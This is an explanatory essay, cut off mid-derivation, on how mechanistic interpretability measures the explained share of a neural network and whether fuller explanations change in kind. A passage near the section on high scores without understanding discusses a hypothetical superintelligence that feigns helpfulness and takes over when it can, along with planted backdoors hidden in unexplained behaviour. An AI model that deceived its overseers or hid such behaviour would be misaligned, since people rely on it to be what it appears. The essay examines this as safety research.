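# Does explaining more of a neural network change the kind of explanation one gets?

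## What it means to explain part of a neural network

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of AI research that examines the numbers inside a neural network to learn how it computes its outputs. Developers write the procedure by which a network learns, but not what it learns, and the result is a large set of numerical parameters with no documentation. Researchers have explained parts of these networks, such as a component that copies names or a chain of steps that leads from a city to its state capital, but nobody has explained a whole large language model. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write that an analysis often finds one real pathway behind a behaviour but misses the others that contribute to it.

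This incompleteness raises the question of how an explanation changes as it covers more of the network. The newly explained parts might resemble those researchers already understand, so that the explanation mostly gets longer, or they might differ enough to change the account of what the network is doing.

### How a transformer predicts text

Most current language models are transformers, a network design from 2017. A transformer takes in text and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. A token is a word or part of a word, so "unhelpful" might be split into "un" and "helpful". For each token, the model looks up a list of numbers, which its layers then modify step by step. A network's activations are the numbers it computes while processing an input, whereas its parameters stay fixed once training ends. GPT-2 Small, a 2019 OpenAI model that interpretability researchers still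 use because it is small, has 12 layers and carries a list of 768 activations at each token position.

Researchers call this running list the residual stream. Each component reads from the stream and adds its own output back into it. If one leaves aside some rescaling steps, the stream after the last layer is therefore a plain sum:

*final stream = input embedding + outputs of all attention heads + outputs of all MLP layers*

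The input embedding is the list that the model looks up at the start. The model computes its probabilities for the next token from the final stream. The stream is a sum, so a researcher can study what one term contributes. But the terms are not independent, because each component computes its output from what earlier components added to the stream.

Attention heads move information between positions. At each position, a head computes three short lists of numbers called a query, a key and a value. It scores how well the query at the current position matches the keys at that position and all earlier ones, then converts the scores into weights that add up to one. It uses these weights to average the values, multiplies the result by a matrix, and adds it to the stream at the current position. In "Marie lost her keys", a head at "her" might put most of its weight on "Marie" and move information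 about Marie to "her".

A multi-layer perceptron (MLP) layer works on each position separately. It multiplies the stream by a matrix, passes each resulting number through a simple nonlinear function, and multiplies by a second matrix. The units between the two matrices are its neurons. MLP layers often retrieve facts. For example, at the end of "Eiffel Tower", one might add information associated with Paris.

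Training adjusts all the parameters to reduce the loss, which measures how poorly the model predicts text. The loss for each token is −ln *p*, measured in nats, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. The overall loss is the average across tokens. A probability of one half gives 0.69 nats and a probability of one hundredth gives 4.6, so the average loss over two such tokens is about 2.65 nats.

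### Features, superposition and circuits

A feature is a property of the input or of the computation that the model represents in its activations, often as a direction. The more strongly the activations point in that direction, the more strongly the property is present. In a well-known example, researchers at the AI company Anthropic found a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in one of its Claude models. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, recounts in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025) that when they amplified this feature, the model brought up the bridge even in unrelated conversations.

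A single neuron often responds to several seemingly unrelated things, and most neurons do not correspond to one feature. The leading explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions by letting features share them. For example, a layer with two neurons can represent three features as directions in a plane, 120 degrees apart. Reading off one feature then picks up interference from the other two, but this does little harm if the three seldom occur together. Each neuron takes part in representing at least two features, so the neurons are confusing when studied one at a time. Barez and colleagues stress that superposition in large language models remains a hypothesis. Neurons can respond to several things for other reasons, and some features are not single directions.

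Sparse autoencoders are a tool for undoing superposition. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that researchers train on the activations of the first one. It rewrites each list of activations as a weighted sum of directions from a learned dictionary, which may hold many times more directions than the list has numbers:

*activations ≈ strength₁ × direction₁ + strength₂ × direction₂ + …*

Nearly all the strengths are zero for any given input. A sentence about a foggy morning in San Francisco might switch on an entry for the bridge, one for weather and a few dozen more. Training rewards both accurate reconstruction and having few active entries. These goals conflict, so in practice the sum misses part of the original. The dictionary may also be far too small. Anthropic found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized model, and Amodei thinks even a small model may contain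 a billion or more concepts.

Features and components are more informative when researchers can identify how they connect. A circuit is a set of components or features, and the connections between them, that carries out some behaviour. For example, when a Claude model is asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, a "Dallas" feature activates a "Texas" feature, and "Texas" together with "capital" leads to "Austin".

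Another much-studied circuit performs induction, which means continuing a pattern that occurred earlier in the text. Suppose a story mentions "Tessa Quill", with each name a single token, and later reaches "Tessa" again. At "Quill", a head in an early layer has added to the stream the information that the preceding token was "Tessa". At the second "Tessa", a head in a later layer, called the induction head, computes a query that matches this information, puts its weight on "Quill" and raises the probability of "Quill" as the next token.

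### From a list of parts to an explanation

Researchers usually show that a part matters by ablating it. They replace its output with zero, with its average over many texts, or with its output on some other text, and measure what changes. Suppose the model gives "Quill" a probability of 0.8, which falls to 0.2 when the induction head's output is replaced with its average. The surprise at that token rises from 0.22 to 1.61 nats, so the prediction depended on the head.

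That result does not show whether the head copied "Quill" forward or suppressed rival surnames while another head did the copying. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes causal relevance, whether a component affects the output, from causal role, what the component does. It uses an example from neuroscience to warn about inferring role from relevance. A zebra finch's singing breaks down at once when experimenters suddenly silence a certain brain region, but if they destroy the region permanently, the singing suffers for a while and then recovers. The sudden silencing disturbed other circuits downstream, so its effect was a poor guide to the region's own function. In language models, later components can partly make up for an ablated one, by an amount that varies from input to input, so a small effect does not prove that the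 ablated part was unimportant.

Besides identifying which parts matter, an explanation has to give those parts and their connections a meaning and predict what will happen when somebody alters them. On the induction account, for example, the head should raise the probability of "Brook" if the earlier text had "Tessa Brook" in place of "Tessa Quill". If a researcher erases the information that "Tessa" came before "Quill", the head's attention weight should move elsewhere. In a text where nothing repeats, ablating the head should change very little. Any of these predictions could fail. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi) makes this a requirement by defining the field as the production of causal-mechanistic explanations that evidence could show to be false.

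### Half of an attention head

Suppose a researcher writes the induction rule as a short program and replaces the head with it, and the model keeps half of the performance it would lose if the head were ablated. By this measure, the explained share is one half, though other measures can give different results. The remainder is the difference between what the head does and what the program predicts.

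Ryan Greenblatt, Neel Nanda and colleagues debated what the remainder contains, among other things, in *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, a written dialogue published on the web forum LessWrong on 1 December 2023. Greenblatt and Buck Shlegeris, both of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, were the sceptics. Nanda, who leads the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind, defended the field but made many concessions. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, moderated and occasionally joined in.

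The missing half might also be induction. Nanda pointed out that induction comes in many variants. Some match more than one token, some handle a token that had two different successors earlier in the text, and some cope with oddities in how the text splits into tokens. A program for the strict rule covers none of these. A longer program would cover them, and readers would still recognise the head as an induction head.

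The lost performance might also be noise caused by the test itself. The rest of the network was trained with the real head, so any substitute gives it inputs it does not normally receive. For example, replacing the head's output with an average can disrupt the rescaling steps between layers, or remove something that another head normally cancels. Performance lost in this way would be weak evidence of any undiscovered computation in the head.

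The missing half might instead hold a different mechanism, one that no list of induction variants would include. Nanda agreed that a "genuinely different algorithm" in the unexplained half would be very bad news. Shlegeris gave an example of how a partial account could conceal one. A neuron that researchers had reported as firing on French text, and that would naturally be labeled a "French neuron", might be doing something nobody understands, but only on French text. Greenblatt added that a model may have many apparent French neurons, which can hardly all be doing the same job, so much of each one's usefulness probably lies in the difference between the value its label predicts and its actual value.

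The figure of one half is realistic. Nanda's best example of an explained component was a head in GPT-2 Small that lowers the probability of words the model was about to repeat from earlier in the text. The account recovered 77 percent of the head's effect on the loss, and a more specific version recovered 30 to 40 percent. A reader cannot tell from either number which of the three possibilities makes up the rest.

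Nanda and Shlegeris agreed that a small set of relevant components is not yet an explanation until someone interprets the components and their connections. Greenblatt and Shlegeris thought explanations at this level could easily miss the abilities that matter most in advanced models, and Greenblatt put the share needed for large models at around 99 percent. Nanda thought an account of an important part, or just the gist, could be useful well short of that, and the dialogue ended without a consensus.

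The argument has since shifted to what researchers should aim for. This is a slightly different question, because someone can think partial explanations are good enough for practical work and still expect surprises in the parts left unexplained. By the time Robert Wiblin interviewed him for a podcast in July 2025, Nanda had given up his earlier hope of reverse-engineering models completely. His team announced the change late that year in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, which recommends that researchers judge their work by success on concrete safety problems and argues that a very incomplete understanding can be enough for these. Leo Gao defended the older goal in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, also published in late 2025. He wants to understand networks fully, starting with small ones, but admits that this may be impossible. A commenter replied that no human could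 hold all the detail such an understanding would need. Barez and colleagues' 2026 survey lists the pragmatic and ambitious programmes as two separate orientations within the field.

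## How the explained fraction is measured

Nanda's percentages for the head in GPT-2 Small are shares of the head's effect on the loss. Researchers also report shares of the variation in a layer's activations, of training compute, of components and of prompts. One explanation scores over 95 percent on one of these measures and about 2 percent on another.

### Loss recovered

A common measure for sparse autoencoders compares three losses on the same text. L_model is the loss of the unmodified model. L_explained is the loss when the explanation's output replaces the part it explains. L_baseline is the loss when something uninformative, usually zeros, replaces that part.

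*loss recovered = (L_baseline − L_explained) / (L_baseline − L_model)*

A score of 0 means the explanation does no better than the zeros, and a score of 1 means the swap leaves the model's performance unchanged. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) still reports this measure for autoencoders on Pythia-70M, a small open model.

Suppose a model has a loss of 2.0 nats. Replacing one layer's residual stream with zeros raises the loss to 7.5, and replacing it with an autoencoder's reconstruction raises it to 2.25. The autoencoder has recovered 5.25 of the 5.5 nats added by the zeros, or 95.5 percent.

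The weak point of this measure is its baseline. Replacing the whole residual stream with zeros leaves a model that barely works, so even a very poor account can score highly, as Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) point out in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*. The choice of baseline also changes the score. Guessing uniformly among 50,000 tokens gives a loss of 10.8 nats, and with that as the baseline the invented autoencoder would score 97.2 percent.

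In contrast, an explanation of a small part can score low even if it barely raises the model's loss. If ablating one attention head raises the invented model's loss from 2.0 to 2.02, and a researcher's program for the head brings it back to 2.01, the program scores only 50 percent. Yet the model performs much better with this program than with the autoencoder, so scores for parts of different sizes are not comparable.

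The score can also rise while the explanation stays the same. *Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes a method that fine-tunes the language model around a finished autoencoder without changing the autoencoder. This closed 30 to 55 percent of the gap between the loss with the autoencoder and the original loss. Closing 40 percent of the gap would lower the invented model's loss from 2.25 to 2.15 and raise its score to 97.3 percent. The dictionary would contain nothing new, but the rest of the network would have adapted to its errors. This suggests that part of the original shortfall came from the swap and not from missing features. However, the fine-tuned network is no longer quite the one the researcher wanted to explain.

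### Variance explained

Researchers can also skip the loss and ask how closely the explanation reproduces the activations themselves. They compare the squared error of each reconstruction with the squared distance of the real activations from their mean. Two versions of this are in circulation. One averages before dividing:

*variance explained = 1 − (average squared error) / (average squared distance from the mean)*

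The other divides separately for each token's activations and then averages the ratios:

*variance explained = 1 − average of (squared error / squared distance from the mean)*

For example, one token's activations might lie at a squared distance of 100 from the mean and have a squared reconstruction error of 10, while another's have a squared distance of 1 and a squared error of 0.9. Averaging the errors and the distances across tokens before dividing gives an explained fraction of 89 percent. Computing the fraction for each token and then averaging gives 50 percent, because the poorly reconstructed token near the mean then counts as much as the other one.

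Stefan Heimersheim, an interpretability researcher at Apollo Research, noticed this difference when his numbers didn't match those of SAEBench, a standard test suite for sparse autoencoders. He thinks averaging first is the sensible definition because it matches the usual one in statistics. In the autoencoders he checked, the two versions were roughly proportional, so either will usually rank autoencoders in the same order. But comparing percentages from different studies can mislead if the studies used different versions.

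Heimersheim also tested how well a method that does not treat activations as sums of features would score. He sorted the activations of two layers of Pythia-70M into 4,096 or 16,384 clusters and replaced each activation with the centre of its cluster. The cluster centres explained 72 to 87 percent of the variance, about as much as basic sparse autoencoders but less than better ones, which often exceed 90 percent. Since clustering does nearly as well, an autoencoder's good score does not show that activations really are sums of features. He described the test as a weekend experiment and thought the autoencoders in the comparison might be weak.

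Variance is also a poor guide to importance. Activations may vary a lot along a direction that later layers don't use, and very little along one that determines the next token. An autoencoder can therefore reproduce nearly all the variance and still leave out information that the model's output depends on.

### Compute equivalent

Loss gets harder to reduce as it falls. A small model quickly learns which words are common and which tend to follow each other, while later gains of a few hundredths of a nat can take many times more training. Measures that count each nat equally don't reflect this difference. The compute equivalent is instead the amount of compute needed to train a model normally to the same loss as the model with the explanation put in.

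Loss tends to fall with training compute along a smooth curve towards a floor, because no model can predict text perfectly. Let *C* be training compute as a fraction of what the invented model received, and suppose its curve has a floor of 1.7 and an exponent of 0.15:

*loss = 1.7 + 0.3 × C^(−0.15)*

At *C* = 1 this gives the model's own loss of 2.0, which is 0.3 above the floor. With the autoencoder inserted, the loss of 2.25 is 0.55 above the floor. Setting 0.3 × *C*^(−0.15) equal to 0.55 and solving for *C* gives

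*C = (0.3 / 0.55)^(1/0.15) ≈ 0.018*

With the autoencoder that recovered 95.5 percent of the loss inserted, the model has the same loss as one trained with about 2 percent of the compute. The two percentages differ so much because the exponent relating loss to compute is small, which makes a small rise in loss equivalent to a large cut in training compute.

The best-known real figure comes from OpenAI, where Gao and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder with 16 million entries on GPT-4's residual stream in 2024, five-sixths of the way through the network. When they replaced the original activations with the autoencoder's reconstructions, the loss matched that of a model trained with 10 percent of GPT-4's pretraining compute. According to a footnote, the same autoencoder recovered 98.2 percent of the loss relative to a baseline in which the activations are set to zero.

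Lucius Bushnaq, an interpretability researcher now at Goodfire, called this the best result he knew of. He guessed that most sparse autoencoders were worth between 1 and 10 percent of the original compute, or less, and said he would be surprised if anyone had reached half on a model that was not tiny. He thought many people outside the field had missed this because papers report losses on a linear scale, where going from 1.5 to 2.0 nats looks no worse than going from 4.5 to 5.0. In his view, an autoencoder could miss most of a model's features and still raise the loss by only a fraction of a nat, because the features it captures handle the common cases.

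Few researchers have published compute equivalents since, and the available ones are for small models. In *Partially Rewriting a Transformer in Natural Language*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) replaced the MLP in the sixth layer of Pythia 160M with a transcoder, which is similar to a sparse autoencoder but predicts an MLP's output from its input. The loss rose to that of a checkpoint, a copy of the model saved during training, that had seen 25 percent of the data. Using a sparse autoencoder on the residual stream at the same layer raised the loss to roughly that of the 10 percent checkpoint. These estimates are loose because the checkpoints' losses on the test prompts did not fall steadily over training.

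A language model then wrote a one-sentence explanation for each entry of the transcoder's dictionary, and another language model used these explanations to predict which entries would be active and how strongly. When these predictions replaced the real activation strengths, the model being explained performed only as well as a checkpoint trained on 10 to 15 percent of the data. Replacing the MLP's output with zeros hurt performance about as much.

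The figures above, including the 25 percent for the transcoder and the 10 percent for GPT-4, are scores for dictionaries whose entries nobody has to understand. When the test relied on the written explanations, they did barely better than no explanation at all. Even an empty explanation of one MLP has a compute equivalent of 10 to 15 percent rather than zero, because the rest of the network keeps working when only that MLP is missing.

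*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) reports the measure for an entire small model with 67 million parameters. The method splits the weight matrices into simple pieces and estimates which pieces the model needs at each token. With all the pieces switched on, the loss is 2.72 against the original 2.71, and this small rise reduces the compute equivalent to 82.4 percent. But the pieces together are nearly a copy of the original weights, so that figure is little evidence of how well anyone can explain a prediction. With only the pieces marked as needed, about 205 of 10,000 at each token, the loss is 2.94 and the compute equivalent is 11.8 percent. Under the strictest cutoff for counting a piece as needed, the loss is 3.02 and the compute equivalent is 8.0 percent. Measured against uniform guessing, all of these variants would recover between 96 and 99.9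 percent of the loss.

Bushnaq and colleagues compare their results favourably with the GPT-4 autoencoder because they decomposed a whole model, while Gao and colleagues replaced the activations at one layer. They warn that the comparison assumes both models used their training compute about as efficiently, which may be false. Gao and colleagues estimate the compute needed to train a comparable model, whereas Bushnaq and colleagues read it off the original model's training curve. Reading from the curve tends to give a higher compute figure, because a checkpoint from the middle of a long run usually predicts worse than a model trained specifically for that smaller budget.

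When researchers use a fitted curve, small changes in the fit greatly affect the result. If the floor in the invented example were 1.5 instead of 1.7, with the exponent unchanged, the loss with the same autoencoder inserted would correspond to 6.7 percent of the compute. Models with equal loss can also differ in ability. GPT-4 with an autoencoder inserted might know obscure facts that no model trained on a tenth of the compute would know, and fail at something that such a model does easily.

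### Share of the gap to a smaller model

A simpler alternative avoids curves by taking a smaller model as the baseline:

*share of the gap = (L_small − L_explained) / (L_small − L_large)*

Here L_large is the loss of the model under study. If a smaller model has a loss of 2.5, the invented autoencoder closes half of the gap between 2.5 and 2.0. This comparison focuses on what the larger model learned beyond the smaller one, so it is closer to Greenblatt's worry that explanations might miss exactly the abilities of advanced models. Zeros and uniform guessing are much easier baselines to beat.

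The score depends on which smaller model the researcher picks for comparison. The autoencoder closes only 17 percent of the gap when the smaller model has a loss of 2.3, and its score is negative when that model has a loss of 2.2. A negative score means that the large model with the autoencoder inserted predicts text worse than the small model does.

### Shares of components and prompts

Some claims about coverage are simple counts, such as "we can explain 900 of the 1,000 neurons in this layer":

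*share of components = components with an adequate explanation / all components*

Measuring the fraction of components explained treats all components as equally important. If 900 of 1,000 neurons are explained, the remaining 100 might still contribute more to the model's predictions than the 900 combined. With a learned dictionary, the total number of components also depends on the dictionary size the researcher chooses. Bushnaq and colleagues trained transcoders with 4,000 and 32,000 entries on the same model, and the number of entries in use grew roughly in proportion to dictionary size. Two hundred explained entries would be 5 percent of the smaller dictionary and under 1 percent of the larger one.

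Researchers also have to decide what counts as an adequate explanation. For large dictionaries, they have one language model describe each entry and another score the description. Gao and colleagues describe a component that was active at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". A description that covered every "stop" still scored well, because the scoring gave too little weight to false alarms. These add up quickly because most entries are inactive at any given time. In Paulo and Belrose's transcoder, only 32 of 32,768 entries are active at a time. If the descriptions correctly ruled out 99 percent of the inactive entries, they would still switch on over 300 by mistake, ten times the number that should be active. In practice, they correctly ruled out only about 80 percent of the inactive entries.

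The scoring procedure itself adds variation. Van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, tried four scoring methods on two models and concluded that the variation in scores comes mainly from differences in how researchers run the procedure. Chanin, in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, audited the measures in SAEBench and advises against using two of them. When he reran the others on the same autoencoder, the results were noisier than researchers had assumed.

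Researchers who trace circuits often count prompts instead:

*share of prompts = prompts on which the explanation passes a test / all prompts tried*

An explanation might pass on a prompt if it correctly predicts what happens to the model's answer when someone alters a feature. The score then depends on which prompts are used. Suppose an explanation of how a model names capitals passes on 90 of 100 questions about American states. A researcher then replaces half of those with questions about countries, which the model answers in a different way, and the explanation passes on only 5 of these 50. Its score falls to about 50 percent, although neither the model nor the explanation has changed.

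### Precision as a dial

Dmitry Vaintrob thinks the choice of measure obscures a more basic choice, which is how precisely to interpret the network. In *Dmitry’s Koan* he argues that "there is only interpreting a neural network at a given scale of precision."

He makes the point with two absurd extremes. The coarse one explains a large Llama model by counting how often each word follows the two or three words before it. These counts account for almost all of Llama's improvement if the baseline is the loss of an untrained transformer. But a program that uses only these counts predicts text worse than GPT-1, OpenAI's first GPT model, and nobody would consider it an explanation of Llama.

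At the finest level of detail, an explanation would have to cover all the noise in the weights, which comes from errors in the training data, the limited size of the sample, and random choices during training. It would also have to cover approximation error, because a network built from straight-line pieces can come close to a smooth curve but never match it exactly.

Vaintrob thinks it is still too demanding to require an explanation of everything that improves the model's predictions on new text, even if the rest is ignored. Suppose fans have posted a line from an obscure story a few dozen times across the internet. A model that memorises the line will predict new text slightly better, because the line will turn up again, but few people would want an explanation of the model to include it. He sees a continuous range from such lines to general mechanisms, such as one that handles concepts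 related to Paris, with no obvious cutoff.

He therefore proposes to set the precision deliberately by using worse versions of the same model. The researcher makes a series of these, measures the loss of each, and runs her experiment on the one whose loss matches the precision she wants. For example, suppose she believes that a model's late layers only tidy up information from earlier ones. She can interfere with the late layers in a way that should be harmless if she is right. This will do some damage to the full model, but if it leaves a worse version's predictions almost unchanged, her account is close to complete at that version's level of precision.

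To make the worse versions, Vaintrob prefers to start from the finished model and let its weights drift, mixing ordinary training steps with random noise until the loss reaches the chosen level. He expects the noise to destroy memorised lines first and leave the general mechanisms intact, because memorised lines take up a lot of a network's capacity for very little gain. Training checkpoints could also serve as the worse versions, but he suspects that early ones contain many narrow tricks that later training replaces with general ones.

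Heimersheim liked the idea of expressing losses in terms of weaker models, but asked why anyone should build the intermediate versions when the aim is to explain the original. Vaintrob compared building them to heating hydrogen gas until its molecules split, so that one can study the individual atoms. A worse version of the model may similarly keep the mechanism of interest while losing many small effects that would obscure it.

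He proposed this as a programme for experiments and had no results yet. He also doubted whether loss was the best measure of precision. But if he is right about the order in which mechanisms disappear, a coarse explanation would leave out most of what makes the model capable, while a very detailed one would leave out mainly memorised text and noise.

### High scores without understanding

A copy of a network explains all of the network's performance, so it gets a perfect score on any loss-based measure. Similarly, Gao and colleagues note that an unlimited dictionary could reconstruct every possible activation perfectly by giving each its own entry, without revealing any structure. A score therefore means little unless the explanation's size is limited. A method called surprise accounting builds in such a limit by counting the explanation's length against its score.

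Vojtěch Kovařík, an AI safety researcher, raised a different problem in an online exchange with Greenblatt. He imagined a dangerous superintelligence that pretends to be a helpful assistant and behaves like one except when it could take over the world. The explanation "it behaves like a helpful assistant" would account for 100 percent of the loss because the test data includes no opportunity for a takeover, but anyone who relied on that score would still be in danger. The score would be safe to act on if people deployed the explanation in place of the system, or if the score were measured on the inputs that matter, but nobody knows in advance which inputs those are.

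Greenblatt replied that explaining a high share of the loss in terms a person can understand would be impressive on most tasks and would have to involve real progress. He made an exception for tasks where people already know a good algorithm. For example, anybody can write a program that sorts lists perfectly, but that would not show that a network sorts the same way. For such tasks he wanted causal scrubbing, a test that swaps activations between inputs whenever the explanation implies that the swap should make no difference.

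Kovařík accepted much of this. He revised his claim to say that the share of loss explained is not enough for guarantees, and allowed that it could be a good way to track progress in the field. Greenblatt agreed, but added that a researcher who could explain 99.9 percent of the training loss, and confirm it with causal scrubbing, would probably understand almost everything interesting that training had put into the model. A deceptive model would probably reason about its deception on a fair share of ordinary inputs, so an explanation that good would have to include that reasoning. But he wrote that the missing 0.1 percent could still include behavior that kills people, or that someone could have planted a backdoor that training did not produce.

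Whether the score can reveal a dangerous mechanism therefore depends largely on how often the mechanism runs. Kovařík's example has no effect on the test data, so no average over those data could reveal it, however close to 100 percent the score came. Greenblatt's answer works for mechanisms that are active on ordinary text, but even then an average gives a rare mechanism very little weight. If leaving out a mechanism raises the loss by 5 nats at one token in a million, the average loss rises by 0.000005 nats.

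### Which last 10 percent?

For the same invented model, the measures divide up what is left to explain quite differently. The smaller model in the third column has a loss of 2.5.

| Loss with the explanation put in | Loss recovered | Share of the gap to the smaller model | Compute equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.55 | 90% | −10% | 0.1% |
| 2.25 | 95.5% | 50% | 2% |
| 2.124 | 97.7% | 75% | 10% |
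| 2.033 | 99.4% | 93% | 50% |
| 2.005 | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

When the explained fraction is measured by loss recovered, the last 10 percent begins at a loss of 2.55. An explanation with that loss performs like a model trained with a thousandth of the compute. It predicts text worse than the smaller model does, so nearly everything the larger model does better than the smaller one is still unexplained. When the fraction is measured by compute equivalent, the last 10 percent begins at a loss of 2.005 and covers 0.005 nats, much of which could come from memorised text. Steady progress on one measure can also look like a sudden jump on another.

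Which part of a network's behavior "the last 10 percent" refers to depends on the measure. Expecting new mechanisms in the last 10 percent of loss recovered is a modest prediction, because that range covers most of what distinguishes a strong model from a weak one. The same prediction is far bolder for the last 10 percent of compute equivalent.

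## What would count as a change in kind

The choice of measure determines where the last 10 percent of an explanation begins, but not what would make that part different in kind from the rest. People who expect a difference may have in mind new kinds of mechanism, corrections to earlier accounts, a different form of explanation, or conclusions that a partial account could not support. Evidence for one is often not evidence for the others, so each needs its own definition and a test it could fail. All four compare two explanations of the same model on the same inputs, and the fuller explanation is the one with the higher explained share on the same measure.

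### Four possible changes

A change of content occurs when the newly explained part contains mechanisms of a different type from those already explained. Whether two mechanisms are of the same type depends on how coarsely one describes them. All attention heads do the same arithmetic with different numbers, so a coarse enough description puts them all in one type, and a fine enough one puts each in its own. For a fair test, researchers therefore need to list the types, with criteria for each, before they extend the explanation. Judges who don't know which parts are newly explained then classify both the old and new parts. If the new parts fit the list about as often as the old ones, there was no change of content.

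Whether a part counts as a new kind can depend on how the list is worded. Suppose the list has an entry for induction, and the new part is a head that, at the word "physician", attends to an earlier "doctor" and predicts whatever followed it. This head is something new if the entry requires the two words to be identical, but it is another induction head if the entry only requires matching the current word with an earlier one and copying what came next.

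Revision means that the fuller explanation shows the earlier one was wrong or described the wrong thing. Adding cases that nobody had claimed to cover doesn't count. To test for revision, researchers return to the inputs and components the earlier explanation covered, find an intervention for which the two explanations predict different results, and carry it out. The test is negative if the earlier predictions hold within the error the original researchers allowed.

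Comparing outputs is not enough, because an explanation that matches every output can still get the steps wrong and need revising. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call agreement on outputs *behavioural faithfulness*. They use *explanatory faithfulness* for a close match between the explanation's intermediate values and the model's activations at each layer.

Some results would be hard to classify. For example, researchers might report that an attention head copies names, and a fuller account might hold that it copies capitalised words, most of which are names. If the head then copied lower-case names at half its usual strength, the result would fall midway between the original account's prediction of full strength and the new account's prediction of none. One could call the original account refuted or roughly right, depending on how much error the researchers had allowed for.

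An explanation changes in form when explaining more of the network requires a different type of object, such as a geometric account or a list of cases in place of a short rule. The new form must be necessary, since anyone can rewrite a rule as a list. Researchers can check this by extending the old form as far as it will go and comparing lengths. If the old form can explain as much of the network without growing much longer than the new one, the new form is convenient but not required.

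For example, suppose a model keeps track of which of eight compass directions a character in a story is facing. An early account has one feature for each direction and a 64-entry table that gives the result of each of eight possible turns from each direction. A fuller account places the directions on a circle and treats a turn as a rotation. The rotation is shorter, but a person can easily read 64 entries, so it is debatable whether the circle is necessary. With 360 directions and 360 turns, the table would need 129,600 entries, and the argument for the circle would be much stronger. An intervention could also help settle the question, because activations halfway between those for north and north-east would mean north-north-east on the circle but have no meaning in the table.

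A change of use occurs when the fuller explanation supports a type of conclusion that the partial one cannot, for example that a mechanism is absent. Researchers could test this by planting a mechanism in half of a set of models. One team would receive partial explanations and another would receive fuller ones, and both would say which models contain the mechanism. If the teams do equally well, the extra explanation has not changed what they can conclude.

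But suppose the team with partial explanations is wrong about 20 percent of the models, and the team with fuller ones about 5 percent. Both teams drew the same type of conclusion, and one was more reliable. If a company's rules allow it to release a model only when the team's error rate is below 10 percent, the fuller explanations permit a decision that the partial ones do not. But another company might set the cutoff at 25 percent, which both teams would meet.

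### One change without the others

An explanation can be revised without adding a new kind of mechanism. Suppose researchers believe that one head copies "Quill" forward and that a second head suppresses rival surnames. After explaining more of the network, they find that they had the two heads reversed. Both accounts include copying and suppression, so there is no change of content, but the earlier account was wrong about what each head does.

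New content can also leave all the earlier explanations unchanged. Researchers who have explained how a model continues repeated names may later find that it adds numbers by a method unlike any they have seen, but their explanation of the names would still be correct.

An explanation can change in form alone when a model handles irregular cases. An account of how a model forms English plurals might begin with the rule "add s" and a few remembered exceptions. As researchers explain more of the model's performance, they add "oxen", "geese" and hundreds of other exceptions, until the account is mostly a list. But the original account already included looking up exceptions, and its rule is still correct for the words it covers.

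A change of use can occur without any of the other three. Suppose researchers find that 38 of the 40 components in a tiny network only copy, and then find that the last two do the same. They have discovered no new mechanism and corrected nothing, but they can now say that every component only copies.

### Changes that come from something else

The two explanations may differ because researchers switched methods. Heimersheim's cluster centres explained about as much variance as basic sparse autoencoders, although a list of clusters and a sum of features are different types of object. If a researcher had moved from clusters to a better autoencoder, both the share of variance explained and the form of the explanation would have changed, and the researcher could easily have attributed the new form to the larger share. To separate the effects of share and method, researchers have to increase the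 share while keeping the method fixed, and also compare different methods that explain the same share.

They may also have moved to a stronger model. Evan Hubinger (2019), in *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, describes a curve that Olah, who then led an interpretability team at OpenAI, liked to use to show how a model's interpretability changes with its strength. Very simple models, such as linear regression, are easy to understand. Somewhat stronger ones are confusing, and Olah's theory was that they lack the capacity to express the concepts they need and rely on muddled versions. Even stronger models have clearer concepts. Olah's example was that InceptionV1, an image classifier, is easier to interpret than the older AlexNet. He expected this trend to continue until roughly human-level performance, after which the concepts would still be clear but increasingly alien to people.

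Hubinger warns that the post is his own interpretation of Olah's beliefs. The curve was a hypothesis, and the post supports it by comparing only one pair of networks. Even if it is right, its horizontal axis is the strength of the model, not how much of the model anyone has explained. Hubinger reports that Olah thought enough effort could turn a network into code that people can understand, though the code might be as large as the core of the Linux operating system. So Olah could expect concepts to change in kind as models get stronger, while expecting the explanation of any one model mainly to get longer.

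The share of a network that has been explained is easy to confuse with the strength of the model when researchers measure that share by comparison with a smaller model. Alien concepts that appear only in strong models would then also appear only after much of the network had been explained.

Training is a third source of confusion. Networks sometimes acquire a mechanism within a short stretch of training, though researchers still debate how many of the abilities that seem to emerge suddenly really do. A new mechanism changes the network itself, so the explanation could change even if the explained share was 100 percent both before and after. Vaintrob's proposal to study worse versions of a model runs into this problem if those versions are training checkpoints. A researcher studying them in order might see one mechanism replace another, although the finished model contains only the later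 one.

### A smooth measure and a sudden split

An explanation can change in kind as it gets more detailed, even if the explained share rises smoothly. A small example from data compression shows how.

Suppose half of a large set of numbers are +1 and the other half are −1, and someone wants to summarise them with a few typical values, or prototypes. Rose (1998), in *Deterministic Annealing for Clustering, Compression, Classification, Regression, and Related Optimization Problems*, describes a method that does this at an adjustable level of precision. It assigns each data point to the prototypes by chance, with nearer prototypes more likely:

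*probability of assigning x to prototype y ∝ exp(−(x − y)² / T)*

*T* is called the temperature, by analogy with physics. At a high temperature the assignments are nearly random, and as the temperature approaches zero each point goes to its nearest prototype. At every temperature the method searches for the prototypes that minimise the average squared error minus *T* times the randomness of the assignments. It moves each prototype to the average of the points assigned to it and repeats until the prototypes stop moving.

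By symmetry, two prototypes for these data will lie at *a* and −*a*. A data point at +1 then goes to the prototype at *a* with probability

*p = 1 / (1 + exp(−4a / T))*

and a data point at −1 goes there with probability 1 − *p*. The average of the points assigned to *a* is *p* − (1 − *p*), or 2*p* − 1, which equals tanh(2*a*/*T*). The prototypes stop moving when

*a = tanh(2a / T)*

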